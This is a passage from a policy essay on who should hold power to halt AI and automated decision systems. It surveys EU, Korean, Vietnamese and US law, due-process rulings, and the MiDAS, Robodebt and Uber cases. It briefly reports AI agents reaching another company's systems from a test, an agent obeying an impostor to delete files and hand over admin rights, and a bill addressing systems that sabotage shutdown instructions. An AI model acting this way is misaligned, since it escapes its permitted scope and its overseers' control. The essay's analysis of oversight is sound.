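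### Could one party hold everything?

The model's provider is one candidate for holding sole power to halt a system. It controls the model and usually knows most about what the model can do. But it earns money while the system runs, and it may learn of a harm only after someone else reports it. Deployers such as banks and hospitals often see the harm first, but they can't inspect the model. Perez contrasts them with airlines, which don't build their aircraft but keep their own engineers and flight data, and can rely on independent accident investigators.

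A public authority has no revenue at stake. But to halt an agent directly, it would need a connection to every point where the agent can be stopped, a safe sequence for the stops, and a way to check that each one had worked. The companies involved may also be in different countries. And if a single authority had this power, one mistaken or politically motivated order could cut off many people. When a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, for instance, the government disclosed no specific security finding.

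However, an authority doesn't have to operate the controls itself, because it can order the companies that control each place to stop. Perez himself writes that authority and capacity need not belong to the same party. A single authority that can command everyone else might then be enough.

Relying on a public authority to order a stop could work for slow dangers, such as a model that has been making the same error for months. It fails when reporting the harm, persuading the authority and waiting for the company to act would take too long. When Hugging Face was attacked, it would have been foolish to wait for an official to identify the attacker. The strongest case is therefore for giving several parties the right to stop what they control, possibly with a public authority above them. That doesn't mean every party needs such a right, or that anyone should be able to stop everything.

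Another worry is that if many people can stop a system, nobody is responsible when it keeps running. This has happened with simpler machines. In *Holzhauer v. Saks*, a 1997 Maryland case that Perez cites, the court would not infer from an escalator accident alone that the operator was at fault. If everyone present can press the button, it may be impossible to say afterwards who is responsible for the stop.

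Antivirus companies, internet domain registries and service providers worked together to contain Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in November 2008. But their cooperation was voluntary, and one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

Naming a single holder doesn't solve the problem, because that person may take the blame for a system she doesn't really control. Legal scholars call such a person a "liability sponge". If the caseworker is the only official holder but can't reach the payment file, the agency can blame her for every missed stop. Attaching a duty to each power is better. The payments office could answer for the file, the AI company for the model, and the agency for confirming that the whole action has stopped. Under a similar proposal from Perez, the law would require whoever controls each place to maintain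 a working stop, and a plan made before deployment would bind every party whose help is needed for a halt.

The worry about responsibility is therefore a strong objection to stop rights without duties, but a much weaker one to dividing power. Dividing power also gives an impostor more people to imitate. In one case that Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner, and the agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. Each additional person with the power to stop a system needs a reliable way to prove who they are.

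### What the law provides

Perez looked for binding stop requirements in forty laws, standards, agreements and company policies on AI, and found them in seven. These are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean laws and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. The proportion means little, because the forty include thirteen American state laws on companion chatbots and about a dozen voluntary codes, standards and company policies. It matters more that only three of the seven apply to a system in operation. The others mostly provide for halting a service or a particular use. The Chinese measures, for example, focus on stopping illegal content and suspending services that break the rules.

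The main provisions in the EU, Korea and Vietnam divide the power to stop as follows.

| Provision | Who acts | On what grounds | What they can halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The person the deployer assigns to oversight, using a stop that the provider must build in | Not specified | The running system |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The deployer, which must suspend use | Reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed | The deployer's own use |
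| EU AI Act, Article 79 | A national market surveillance authority | The system presents a risk and breaks the rules | Availability on the market, or use through a recall |
| EU AI Act, Article 82 | The same authority | A high-risk system follows the rules but still presents a risk | Whatever is needed to remove the risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 83 | The same authority | Continuing formal failures, such as missing documents | Availability on the market, or use through a recall |
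| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission | The Commission's discretion | Availability of a general-purpose model |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | The head of any central government agency, by a request to a developer, provider or user | Imminent harm to life or body | The running system |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence, Article 12 | Developers and providers, or the competent state agency | A serious incident | The running system, or its availability |

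European rules leave quick stops to private parties, and no public authority may use a system's built-in stop button. An authority acting under Article 79 must first give the operator up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall the system. If the operator doesn't, the authority can ban or recall it, and under Article 81 other member states must follow if the measure is found justified. The Commission has more leverage over general-purpose models. A provider that ignores its request to restrict or withdraw one risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

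Fifteen working days is three weeks, but the claimant loses her payments in about two, so she depends on the agency to suspend its own system. The agency must judge the risk largely from what the provider tells it, since the provider writes the instructions for use. The Act requires parties to inform one another, but Perez points out that it doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

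The duty to act can also move away from the party best able to stop the system. If another company puts its name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it, that company becomes the provider. The original company may still run the model. It must then cooperate with the new provider and give it technical access, but mainly to help show that the system meets the rules. The Act has no rules on how the two should cooperate to stop the system.

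The stop button and the deployer's duty to suspend are among the high-risk requirements postponed to 2027 and 2028. Perez says Articles 82 and 83 apply from 2 August 2026, but authorities will probably have little to enforce under them until those requirements apply.

Korea's law gives officials the power to stop a running system but doesn't ensure that the system can be stopped. A company asked to shut a system down in an emergency must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function. And because any central agency may make the request, no particular agency has to be ready to make it. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

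Perez considers Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, the most complete of the national laws he examined in dividing up responsibility for stopping a system. Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, deployers and users must report the incident, and the state can require a suspension. Systems already in use before March have a transition period, during which the authority can also stop them if it finds a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has occurred.

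Perez's survey excludes measures that affect one user and leave the system running for everyone else. He argues that someone contesting a loan or a grade wants a different decision, not a halt to the model. He is right about the model, but that person also needs the agency to suspend its decision until someone reconsiders it. The AI Act's rights to an explanation and to complain do not by themselves entitle her to that suspension.

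### The American kill-switch bills

The United States has no federal AI law that lets an authority halt a running system. The closest state law is California's AI Transparency Act, which concerns the labelling of AI-generated content. If a customer alters a licensed system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours and the customer must stop using the system.

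California has considered stronger measures. S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, along with every derivative they controlled. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The PAUSE Act, a later proposal that also did not become law, would have placed a hold on a companion chatbot's conversations with an individual user. If the user twice expressed a credible crisis within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop conversing with them until a human moderator reviewed the situation. The moderator would have worked for the operator or acted as its agent, so the company would have controlled both the hold and its release.

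The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026, would give a public authority power over systems in operation. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* says it would cover AI systems that were trained with more than $100 million of computing power and earn the company at least $500 million a year. Companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, block users, reduce its computing power, disable particular abilities or shut it down.

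The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such a measure after a "covered incident", which includes a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction or unintended AI behaviour causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate, and the company would carry it out. Defying an emergency order could cost the company $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

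The department would be the single commanding authority discussed above. As expected, its weakness is that it could act only after an incident had occurred, and the company would have up to 15 days to report one. The bill specifies who can order a stop, what they can stop and on what grounds, but Perez notes that it sets no time limit and no conditions for resuming operation. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and receive an answer within five days, but the order would stay in effect meanwhile. The bill also puts no duties on the cloud companies or chip makers whose help a full halt might need.

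The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face intrusion, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced. Broadband Breakfast points out that a covered incident must occur outside structured testing, and that the bill covers systems offered to outside customers. The intrusion began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The model's unreleased status would still be a problem even though the incident arguably left the test when the agents reached another company's systems.

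In late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. He will join the House Democratic leadership in January 2027, which may help the proposal if it has to start again in the new Congress.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, which its sponsors announced in September, would have the federal standards institute write guidelines for identifying and monitoring AI agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The guidelines would help people learn of a danger but would not themselves give anyone the power to stop it.

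The bipartisan Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". As introduced, it would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in several areas, including outside audits and incident reporting. In a summary released on 19 November, one of its sponsors described a version that would keep state laws that give people stronger protection, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no revised bill text had followed.

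## The affected person, and someone who answers to them

The American bills would let officials stop large disasters. The claimant only needs her payments to continue while someone checks the wage record. Either she or someone acting for her could have the right to insist on that.

### Why her side should have a stop right

The affected person often knows facts that the software lacks. The claimant knows that she had one job, and a taxi driver whose route looks suspiciously long may know that the direct road was closed.

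The claimant needs more than a way to pass on this information, because a caseworker can leave her message unread until after the payments end. If the message also suspends the termination, the agency has to deal with it first. Her knowledge is a good reason to let her start a check, but not to let her decide the result, because the rules on savings, part-time work and shared households are complicated and people can be sincerely mistaken about whether they qualify.

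She also bears the loss, so she has a much stronger motive than the agency to catch the error. But she would gain from stopping a correct termination too, since each week of delay brings her another week's payment. Someone else should therefore decide when the hold ends.

The agency arguably also owes her a hearing on moral grounds, even if hearings rarely change the result. It is accusing her of taking money she had no right to, and she should be able to answer before she suffers for it. A hearing three months later might show her the same respect, but only if the agency could then undo all the harm.

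These arguments support splitting the job between two people. Someone on the claimant's side places a short hold, and a neutral reviewer decides when to lift it. The person who places the hold doesn't have to be impartial, any more than a defence lawyer does.

### What makes a holder answerable

If the claimant is in hospital or can't read the letter, someone else has to place the hold. That person answers to her if they must explain their decisions to her and can lose their position, or face some other sanction, for failing her. One can check this by asking who appoints, pays and can dismiss them, and to whom they must explain themselves.

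People who can place a hold on a decision should have to explain inaction as well as action. A caseworker will probably hear from her manager if she places a needless hold, but she may never have to explain ignoring a claimant's phone call.

| Possible holder | Who appoints and pays them | Who can remove them | To whom they owe reasons | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's own reviewer | The agency | The agency | Their manager, and the claimant where the law requires it | Their career depends on the organisation they would have to stop |
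| Ombudsman | Usually parliament or the government | Whoever appointed them | The complainant and the public | Usually acts only after the agency has answered a complaint, and often can only recommend |
| Union representative | The union or its members | The union or its members | The members as a group | May give up one person's case for the sake of the others |
| Lawyer | The claimant chooses; she, a charity or legal aid pays | The claimant | The claimant | Costs money, and must persuade the agency or a court to suspend the decision |
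| Guardian | Usually a court; the person's own assets or public funds pay | The court | The court, and often the person too | May disagree with the person about what is good for them |

The claimant's lawyer can't change the payment file, and the agency reviewer who can change it works for the organisation that wants the money back. The law could require the reviewer either to place a hold when the lawyer asks for one or to refuse in writing before the file closes.

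A holder isn't always loyal to whoever pays them. The state may pay a legal aid lawyer, but she owes her duties to her client, and her professional body can discipline her for neglecting them. The government could still weaken her by cutting the budget until she has only an hour for each case.

Legislators could give ombudsmen the power to suspend an agency's decisions. Ombudsmen are promising candidates because they are independent of the agency and already receive complaints about it. But they would be only weakly answerable to the claimant, who can't remove an ombudsman who ignores her.

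Unions can take on cases that no single worker could afford. According to ITPro's *Uber ordered to reinstate drivers fired by its algorithm*, a Dutch court ordered Uber to reinstate and compensate six drivers. The App Drivers & Couriers Union, which represented five of them, argued that Uber's software had wrongly flagged them for fraud. Uber had not contested the case, so the ruling is weak evidence about the software. The ruling also came after the drivers had lost their work, and the union had no power to keep their accounts open in the meantime.

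### Hearings before the loss

Two US Supreme Court decisions concern when the government must give people a hearing before it stops their benefits. Welfare recipients in New York City could object in writing before the city cut them off, but they got a full hearing only afterwards. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the majority held that a hearing had to come first.

The recipient must get timely notice with detailed reasons, and must be able to present evidence and arguments in person and confront adverse witnesses. She may bring a lawyer, but the state need not supply one. The decision-maker must be impartial, give reasons, and identify the evidence for them. Ballotpedia's *Goldberg v. Kelly* explains that New York's procedure fell short because it did not let recipients appear, in person or through a lawyer, to give evidence and question witnesses.

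The majority's main reason was that someone who qualifies for welfare may have nothing else to live on during a dispute. Having to find food and rent also makes it harder for her to fight the decision. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, predicted that if officials could not easily remove people from the rolls, they would investigate applicants for longer before admitting them, and some needy people would wait without any money. This is a reasonable worry about any stop right that protects people who already receive something, since it may leave those still applying worse off.

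In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court declined to extend the rule to disability benefits. George Eldridge had received these benefits since 1968, and in a 1972 questionnaire he told officials that his condition had not improved. They consulted his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, wrote to him that they thought his disability had ended, and invited him to respond. He wrote back to dispute their account, and they stopped his benefits without an oral hearing. The lower courts had ruled for him because they saw no difference between his need for uninterrupted payments and a welfare recipient's, according to the Social Security Administration's reprint of the case.

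The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to two. It weighed three factors:

1. The private interest that the official action affects.
2. The risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of additional safeguards.
3. The government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

On the first factor, Eldridge lost because disability benefits don't depend on poverty. The majority assumed that a worker who lost them might have other income or could apply for welfare. On the second, it thought doctors' reports were more reliable than the testimony that many welfare cases depend on. According to FindLaw's summary, the majority concluded that these reports and the questionnaires gave enough protection against error. On the third, it expected hearings for everyone, with payments continuing in the meantime,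 to be expensive. Eldridge could also have a full hearing later and recover the missed payments if he won.

This test closely resembles the rule for when a hold is worthwhile. The private interest corresponds to the loss, the second factor to the chance of error and the chance of catching it, and the third to the harm from delay. But the court didn't put numbers on the factors, and the figures it had were hard to interpret. Officials eventually reversed 3.3% of all the relevant decisions, but 58.6% of those that claimants had pursued to a later appeal. Both figures can be accurate, because people with good cases are more likely to persist. They suggest that a hold for people who object would delay fewer decisions for each error caught than a hold for everybody.

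The majority's weakest point was its treatment of losses that back payments cannot repair. The majority acknowledged that a final decision after a hearing typically came more than a year after the benefits stopped. Justice William Brennan's dissent said that in the meantime a lender had foreclosed on the Eldridge family's home and other creditors had repossessed their furniture, so that Eldridge, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed.

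In the United States, the claimant's case would be closer to *Goldberg* than to *Mathews* if her benefit depended on need. But whether a wage entry is a duplicate is a question about documents, so she could probably do without an oral hearing. She mainly needs her payments to continue while someone reads her evidence.

Under federal rules for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, a state must normally send notice at least ten days before it ends someone's coverage. If the person asks for a hearing before the coverage ends, the state must usually continue it until the hearing is decided. If the person loses, the state may recover the cost of that extra coverage from them.

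### Appeals that suspend the decision

Under section 80 of Germany's Code of Administrative Court Procedure, objecting to an official decision, or suing to annul it, normally suspends the decision automatically. The objector usually has a month to act and doesn't first have to show that she is likely to win. The authority can override the suspension by ordering immediate enforcement, but it must generally justify the urgency in writing, and she can ask a court to restore the suspension.

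The rule has large exceptions. An objection doesn't suspend a demand for taxes or an urgent police order, and legislators can exclude other decisions, as they have for basic income support for jobseekers. Someone who objects to losing that benefit stops receiving it anyway, unless a social court grants an urgent order. So a country with a strong general rule has withdrawn it from people in much the same position as the claimant. Even where the rule applies, it only preserves what someone already has, so a refused applicant gets no money by objecting.

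Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has a much faster procedure for hospital patients who think they are going home too soon. A patient can ask an outside body, called a Quality Improvement Organization, to review the discharge. Sections 405.1205 and 405.1206 of the federal Medicare regulations set this timetable for patients in the traditional programme:

| Step | Deadline |
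|---|---|
| The hospital gives the patient written notice of the right to appeal | Within two days of admission, with another copy in the last two days before discharge unless the stay is very short |
| The patient asks for a review, by telephone or in writing | No later than the day of discharge |
| The hospital gives the patient detailed reasons | Noon on the day after the reviewer notifies the hospital |
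| The reviewer decides | Within one day of receiving the information it needs |
| Protection ends if the patient loses | Noon on the day after the reviewer tells the patient |

If the patient asks in time, she can stay in hospital during the review without paying for the extra days, apart from her normal share of the costs. The hospital has to show that the discharge is right. A patient who misses the deadline can still get a review, but she may have to pay for the days she stays in hospital while she waits.

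This is a nearly complete stop right. The patient can invoke it without particular grounds, and the hold lasts a few days, until a reviewer outside the hospital ends it. The reviewer answers more to Medicare, which pays for the review, than to the patient. But Medicare usually pays the hospital a fixed sum for each stay, so an extra day costs the hospital more than it costs Medicare.

The procedure also gives the hospital a reason to act quickly, because the patient keeps her bed until the reviewer has the records and decides. When a decision takes effect during an appeal, the organisation that made it can respond slowly while the appellant bears the consequences. Changing who benefits from delay may speed up appeals more than a deadline that nobody enforces.

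A one-day review suits hospitals because the medical records are already there. An official checking the claimant's wages may need her employer's payroll records, which could take a week to arrive. The hold would have to last that long, or the reviewer would decide without those records and confirm the agency's mistake.

### Michigan took the money first

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud and penalise them, with little or no human involvement. The software compared claims with employers' wage reports, and could spread a person's wages evenly over a quarter, so that she appeared to have worked in weeks when she had claimed benefits. (Australia's Robodebt scheme used a similar average.) The claimant would have known which weeks she had worked.

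MiDAS gave people ten days to answer a multiple-choice questionnaire sent to their online accounts. But many had stopped claiming benefits and no longer looked at those accounts. If they didn't reply, the software could find that they had committed fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount, and it collected by garnishing wages and seizing tax refunds.

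The agency later reviewed these cases and found that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings MiDAS had made alone were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had taken some part. Human involvement may have reduced errors, although staff may also have seen different kinds of cases. Either way, the 44% error rate shows that putting an official somewhere in the process isn't enough.

Plaintiffs challenged the seizures in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. The agency argued that they had sued too late, counting the time limit from its fraud notices. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the limit ran from when the agency took their money. In 2022 it ruled that people could seek damages from the state for property taken without due process. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year, about seven years after the automated findings had ended.

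Given the error rate the agency found, almost any hold would have been worthwhile. Even a rule to leave payments and wages alone until the accused person had opened the notice would have protected many people. The agency could have applied that rule because its own system showed who had not logged in.

### Human intervention under the GDPR and British law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision.

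Article 22 contains no right to suspend a decision during that process. Where its prohibition applies, the claimant shouldn't need one, because the agency may not end her payments until a human has properly considered her case, which amounts to prior approval. But a benefits agency will probably rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law. That law must contain suitable safeguards, and the article lets legislators decide whether those include suspension.

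Britain has gone further in permitting automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the British GDPR, with full effect from 5 February 2026. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes this as a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. A stricter rule remains for decisions that use especially sensitive information, such as health data. The legal charity Public Law Project objected in evidence to Parliament that, for all other decisions, the change would remove people's right not to have a computer decide alone.

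Under the new rules, an organisation must inform the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. None of these four safeguards suspends the decision. Draft guidance from the regulator, the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), treats human intervention as a review after the decision. The reviewer must have the authority to change the result, and spot checks don't satisfy the requirement.

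The organisation has one month to respond to a request, and can take two more months if the case is complex. If the claimant complains on the 24th, the agency can answer as late as the 24th of the following month, three weeks after her rent is due. The draft advises organisations to consider how far people can reverse or mitigate a decision's effects within a certain time. An agency could take that as a reason to suspend a termination, but the guidance contains no instruction to do so. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published in November, still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

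Ministers could add a hold without a new Act of Parliament. The legislation lets them make regulations, with the approval of both Houses, that require further safeguards or specify how and when an organisation must provide the existing ones. A regulation could, for example, require an agency to continue subsistence payments until it has answered the claimant.

Complaining to the regulator is a poor substitute. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that critics accuse the ICO of ignoring thousands of complaints and have threatened legal action. Even if a regulator investigated every complaint, it would seldom finish before the first of the month.

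### The Uber drivers

The Dutch case against Uber shows how long outside enforcement can take. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000 for making fully automated decisions about drivers and telling them too little about those decisions. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the ruling. Uber's software deactivated drivers temporarily for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently if their ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were deactivated.

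The case concerned events between 2018 and 2022 and grew out of complaints by 171 French drivers. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, submitted them as a collective complaint in 2020, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the CNIL, the French regulator. The drivers waited about six years for a ruling that a human should have been involved.

Uber has appealed and disputes some of the facts. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company denies ever having automated permanent deactivations. Uber also told him that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. Even a brief suspension can cost a driver the week's rent. Uber said it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That number doesn't include temporary suspensions.

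A low average rating builds up over many trips, so Uber has plenty of time to have a person review it before deactivating the driver's account. Suspected fraud can be more urgent because the driver may be overcharging passengers now, but Uber could withhold the disputed fares or check his next few trips without stopping all of his work.

A fine doesn't compensate the drivers. The founder of PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, told Sterling that the group was preparing a class action to seek compensation.

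The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account. The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker, or in some cases a representative, can request a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. The directive doesn't reopen the account during those two weeks, so requiring a human decision doesn't help the worker in the meantime if that person approved the suspension carelessly.

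### What could go wrong

Some people would place holds simply to gain time. A claimant who knows that the termination is correct can collect another month's benefit by disputing it. Medicaid's answer is to let states recover the cost, but the threat of a debt also deters honest claimants, especially those who aren't sure of the rules. It would be better to demand repayment only from people who knew that their objection was false. The agency can limit the remaining abuse by allowing one hold for each decision and reviewing it quickly. (Malicious stops by outsiders are a different problem, which a later section covers.)

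Delay can also harm third parties. While a Medicare patient waits for a reviewer, someone in the emergency department may need her bed. The short timetable reduces that harm but doesn't remove it. If a passenger accuses a driver of assault, the company should suspend him at once and hear him soon afterwards, because a mistake in his favour could injure someone. American courts have long allowed officials to act first and hold the hearing later in emergencies. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court allowed city officials to seize and destroy poultry they considered rotten before the owner had a hearing. An agency that only wants its money sooner does not face that kind of emergency.

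A right to stop a decision is worthless to someone who doesn't know about the decision or the right. Michigan's questionnaires are one example. In a survey by the Dutch authority, nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they could ask for a human to intervene in an automated decision, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The agency could instead hold every termination by default, but that is expensive when most terminations are correct.

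The earlier invented figures help to compare these options. Suppose again that 4% of terminations are wrong (40 of every 1,000), a review catches half of the errors, and each hold costs 60. Suppose also that, with an ordinary letter, 30% of the people with wrong decisions ask for a hold, and so do 5% of the others. A clear letter followed by a telephone call doubles both rates.

| Policy | Holds | Wrong terminations on hold | Net benefit if each loss is 2,000 | Net benefit if each loss is 5,000 |
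|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold on request, ordinary letter | 60 | 12 | 8,400 | 26,400 |
| Hold on request, clear letter and call | 120 | 24 | 16,800 | 52,800 |
| Hold every termination | 1,000 | 40 | −20,000 | 40,000 |

For example, the clear letter puts 24 wrong terminations on hold. The review catches 12 of them, which saves 60,000 if each loss is 5,000, and the 120 holds cost 7,200. Holding every termination does better only if each loss exceeds 6,600. These figures suggest that an agency should usually improve its notices before it starts holding every termination, though they leave out the cost of the telephone calls, and real response rates could be very different.

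But the totals don't show who benefits. Even with the better notice, 16 people with wrong terminations don't ask for a hold, and they are probably not a random group. Some will be in hospital, some won't read the language of the letter, and some will have moved. Others may be too frightened of the agency to argue with it. These people may also have the least savings and the fewest friends to fall back on, so their losses could well be above 6,600 even if the average is much lower.

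A default hold for this group alone would cost much less than one for everybody. The agency could continue payments when it has no sign that the person received the notice, or when its records show that she has a guardian or a serious illness. Someone would then have to reach her by phone or in person before the termination took effect. The hold would still miss people who open the letter but don't understand it.

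Making the right easy to use would help them. A Medicare patient can start a review by telephone without explaining the medical issues, which is much easier than writing a legal argument. A welfare adviser or union representative could also place a hold for someone who hasn't asked for one, but should then tell her promptly and let her withdraw it, because she may have to repay the extra money if the termination turns out to be correct.

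## When too few people can or will stop an action

A well-designed hold helps the claimant only if somebody places it. A harmful action can go ahead because nobody has the right to stop it, because whoever has that right cannot use it before the irreversible step, or because they could use it but don't.

These failures need different remedies. If the law lets the claimant complain only after her payments end, someone has to create a right to stop the decision before then. If a caseworker has that right but the payment file closes before the claimant's letter arrives, the agency needs a later deadline or a faster procedure, and adding a second caseworker would not help. If the caseworker has a week and a working way to stop the decision but does nothing, the agency has to find out why. In 340 of the 972 unstopped cases in Perez's incident data, someone could have stopped the action but did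 not.

It can be hard to tell whether people were too late to stop an action or never tried. The Boeing 737 MAX had software that sometimes pushed the aircraft's nose down unexpectedly. Pilots could switch it off, but they knew little about it and had inadequate training. The EDPS's TechDispatch paper describes how they hesitated or struggled to override it in an emergency. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. The pilots first had to work out what was wrong, and they ran out of time, but someone who looked only at the controls might conclude that they had failed to use them.

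### Robodebt

Under a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government reclaimed benefits from people who often owed nothing. The scheme ran for more than four years, although lawyers, staff and tribunal members kept pointing out that the method was inaccurate or unlawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, published its findings in its *Report* (2023), and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet has released an official summary.

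Two departments shared responsibility. Human Services paid benefits and ran the scheme, while Social Services handled policy and legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how Human Services arrived at a debt:

1. It took a person's annual earnings from tax records.
2. It spread them evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year.
3. It compared this average with the earnings she had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
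4. If the average was higher, it invited her to prove that she had not under-reported.
5. If she failed to prove it, it demanded part of the benefit back.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and truthfully reported no earnings for the other half. Her annual earnings were A$26,000, so the average is A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would infer that she had hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work. (Michigan's MiDAS did something similar with quarterly wages.)

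Australian law based benefits on what people actually received each fortnight. Officials had averaged income before, but rarely, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income was steady. In 2014 Human Services compared debts calculated by averaging with manual calculations and found that just over 95% differed. That figure doesn't show how large the differences were, but it was a good reason not to use averages alone. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of people did not respond when the department tried to contact them, and under the scheme's rules, someone who didn't respond could end up with a debt.

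| When | Who raised the problem | Their power over the scheme | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 to January 2015 | Lawyers and policy officials at Social Services | Could advise | Human Services kept the method but removed the references to averaging from its proposal |
| 2016 to January 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at Human Services | Could complain to her managers | She eventually wrote to the head of the department, who did not engage with her concerns |
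| January to April 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman | Could investigate and recommend | Officials misled his office, and he reported that the scheme met legal requirements |
| March 2017 | Terry Carney, a tribunal member | Could set aside one person's debt | Human Services neither appealed nor stopped averaging |
| July 2017 | Peter Hanks, a barrister, in a conference paper | None | The department's chief lawyer sent its head a summary, and nothing changed |
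| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, a law firm that Social Services had hired | Could advise | Officials paid the bill and left the advice in draft |
| March 2019 | The government's own solicitors | Could advise | Human Services took five months to brief the Solicitor-General |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers | Could advise | The government stopped relying on averaging alone eight weeks later |

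None of these people could suspend the scheme. Ministers and the heads of the two departments could, but the government had counted on the savings, and the Royal Commission found that officials were under intense pressure to deliver them. Robodebt therefore combined two of the failures, since the people who saw the problem had no stop right and most of those who had one did not want to use it.

Some people with the power to intervene also lacked information. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that the way officials calculated overpayments would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people referred by the Royal Commission. It found that one official had intentionally misled Social Services staff while they prepared the proposal and another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other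 four of corrupt conduct.

Human Services paused the automated system in January 2017, after weeks of bad publicity, so it could stop the system. The department restarted it after the Ombudsman's report that April. The pause failed because the department that wanted the savings also decided when to restart, and could do so without an honest answer to the legal question.

### Why the tribunal's rulings did not halt it

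People who appealed often won. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal could replace an agency's decision with its own. Its members rejected averaging in 431 cases and accepted it in 114, according to The Canberra Times. (The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* puts the first figure at 424.)

But each ruling helped only one person. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, so other people with debts couldn't cite them. An appeal to the tribunal's second level would have made the cases public, but Human Services didn't appeal. The Royal Commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" and carry on.

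The New Daily (2023) reported that the head of the department's appeals branch told the inquiry her 400 staff could not read all 13,000 of the tribunal's decisions each year. That is a fair excuse for missing an ordinary case, but she had not read the key ruling of March 2017, even though it was on a list of cases her branch prepared for the chief lawyer.

The tribunal members had the knowledge and independence that a good reviewer needs, but they could decide only the case in front of them. A rule could have given their rulings wider effect. For instance, if a tribunal finds an agency's method unlawful, the agency might have to appeal within 28 days or suspend the method for everyone. If the government had stopped averaging after the March 2017 ruling, the practice would have ended 32 months earlier.

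### What ended it

In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton asked the Federal Court to review her debt. Human Services recalculated the debt five days later, and the Royal Commission concluded that the department's strategy was to avoid a ruling on averaging. Deanna Amato brought a second case in June. Masterton's case led the government's solicitors to examine averaging, and their draft advice prompted the Solicitor-General's opinion. In October, barristers advised that the government had no properly arguable defence to Amato's claim.

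The department received the Solicitor-General's opinion on 24 September, but the minister learned of it only on 29 October. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averages alone. Amato won her case the following week with the government's consent. The scheme closed completely in June 2020.

The lawsuits probably succeeded where earlier warnings failed because the government had to answer them. Officials could leave a law firm's advice in draft for a year, but they had to file a response in court by a deadline. A hold that lasts until the agency answers would put similar pressure on the agency, as Medicare's discharge reviews do on hospitals.

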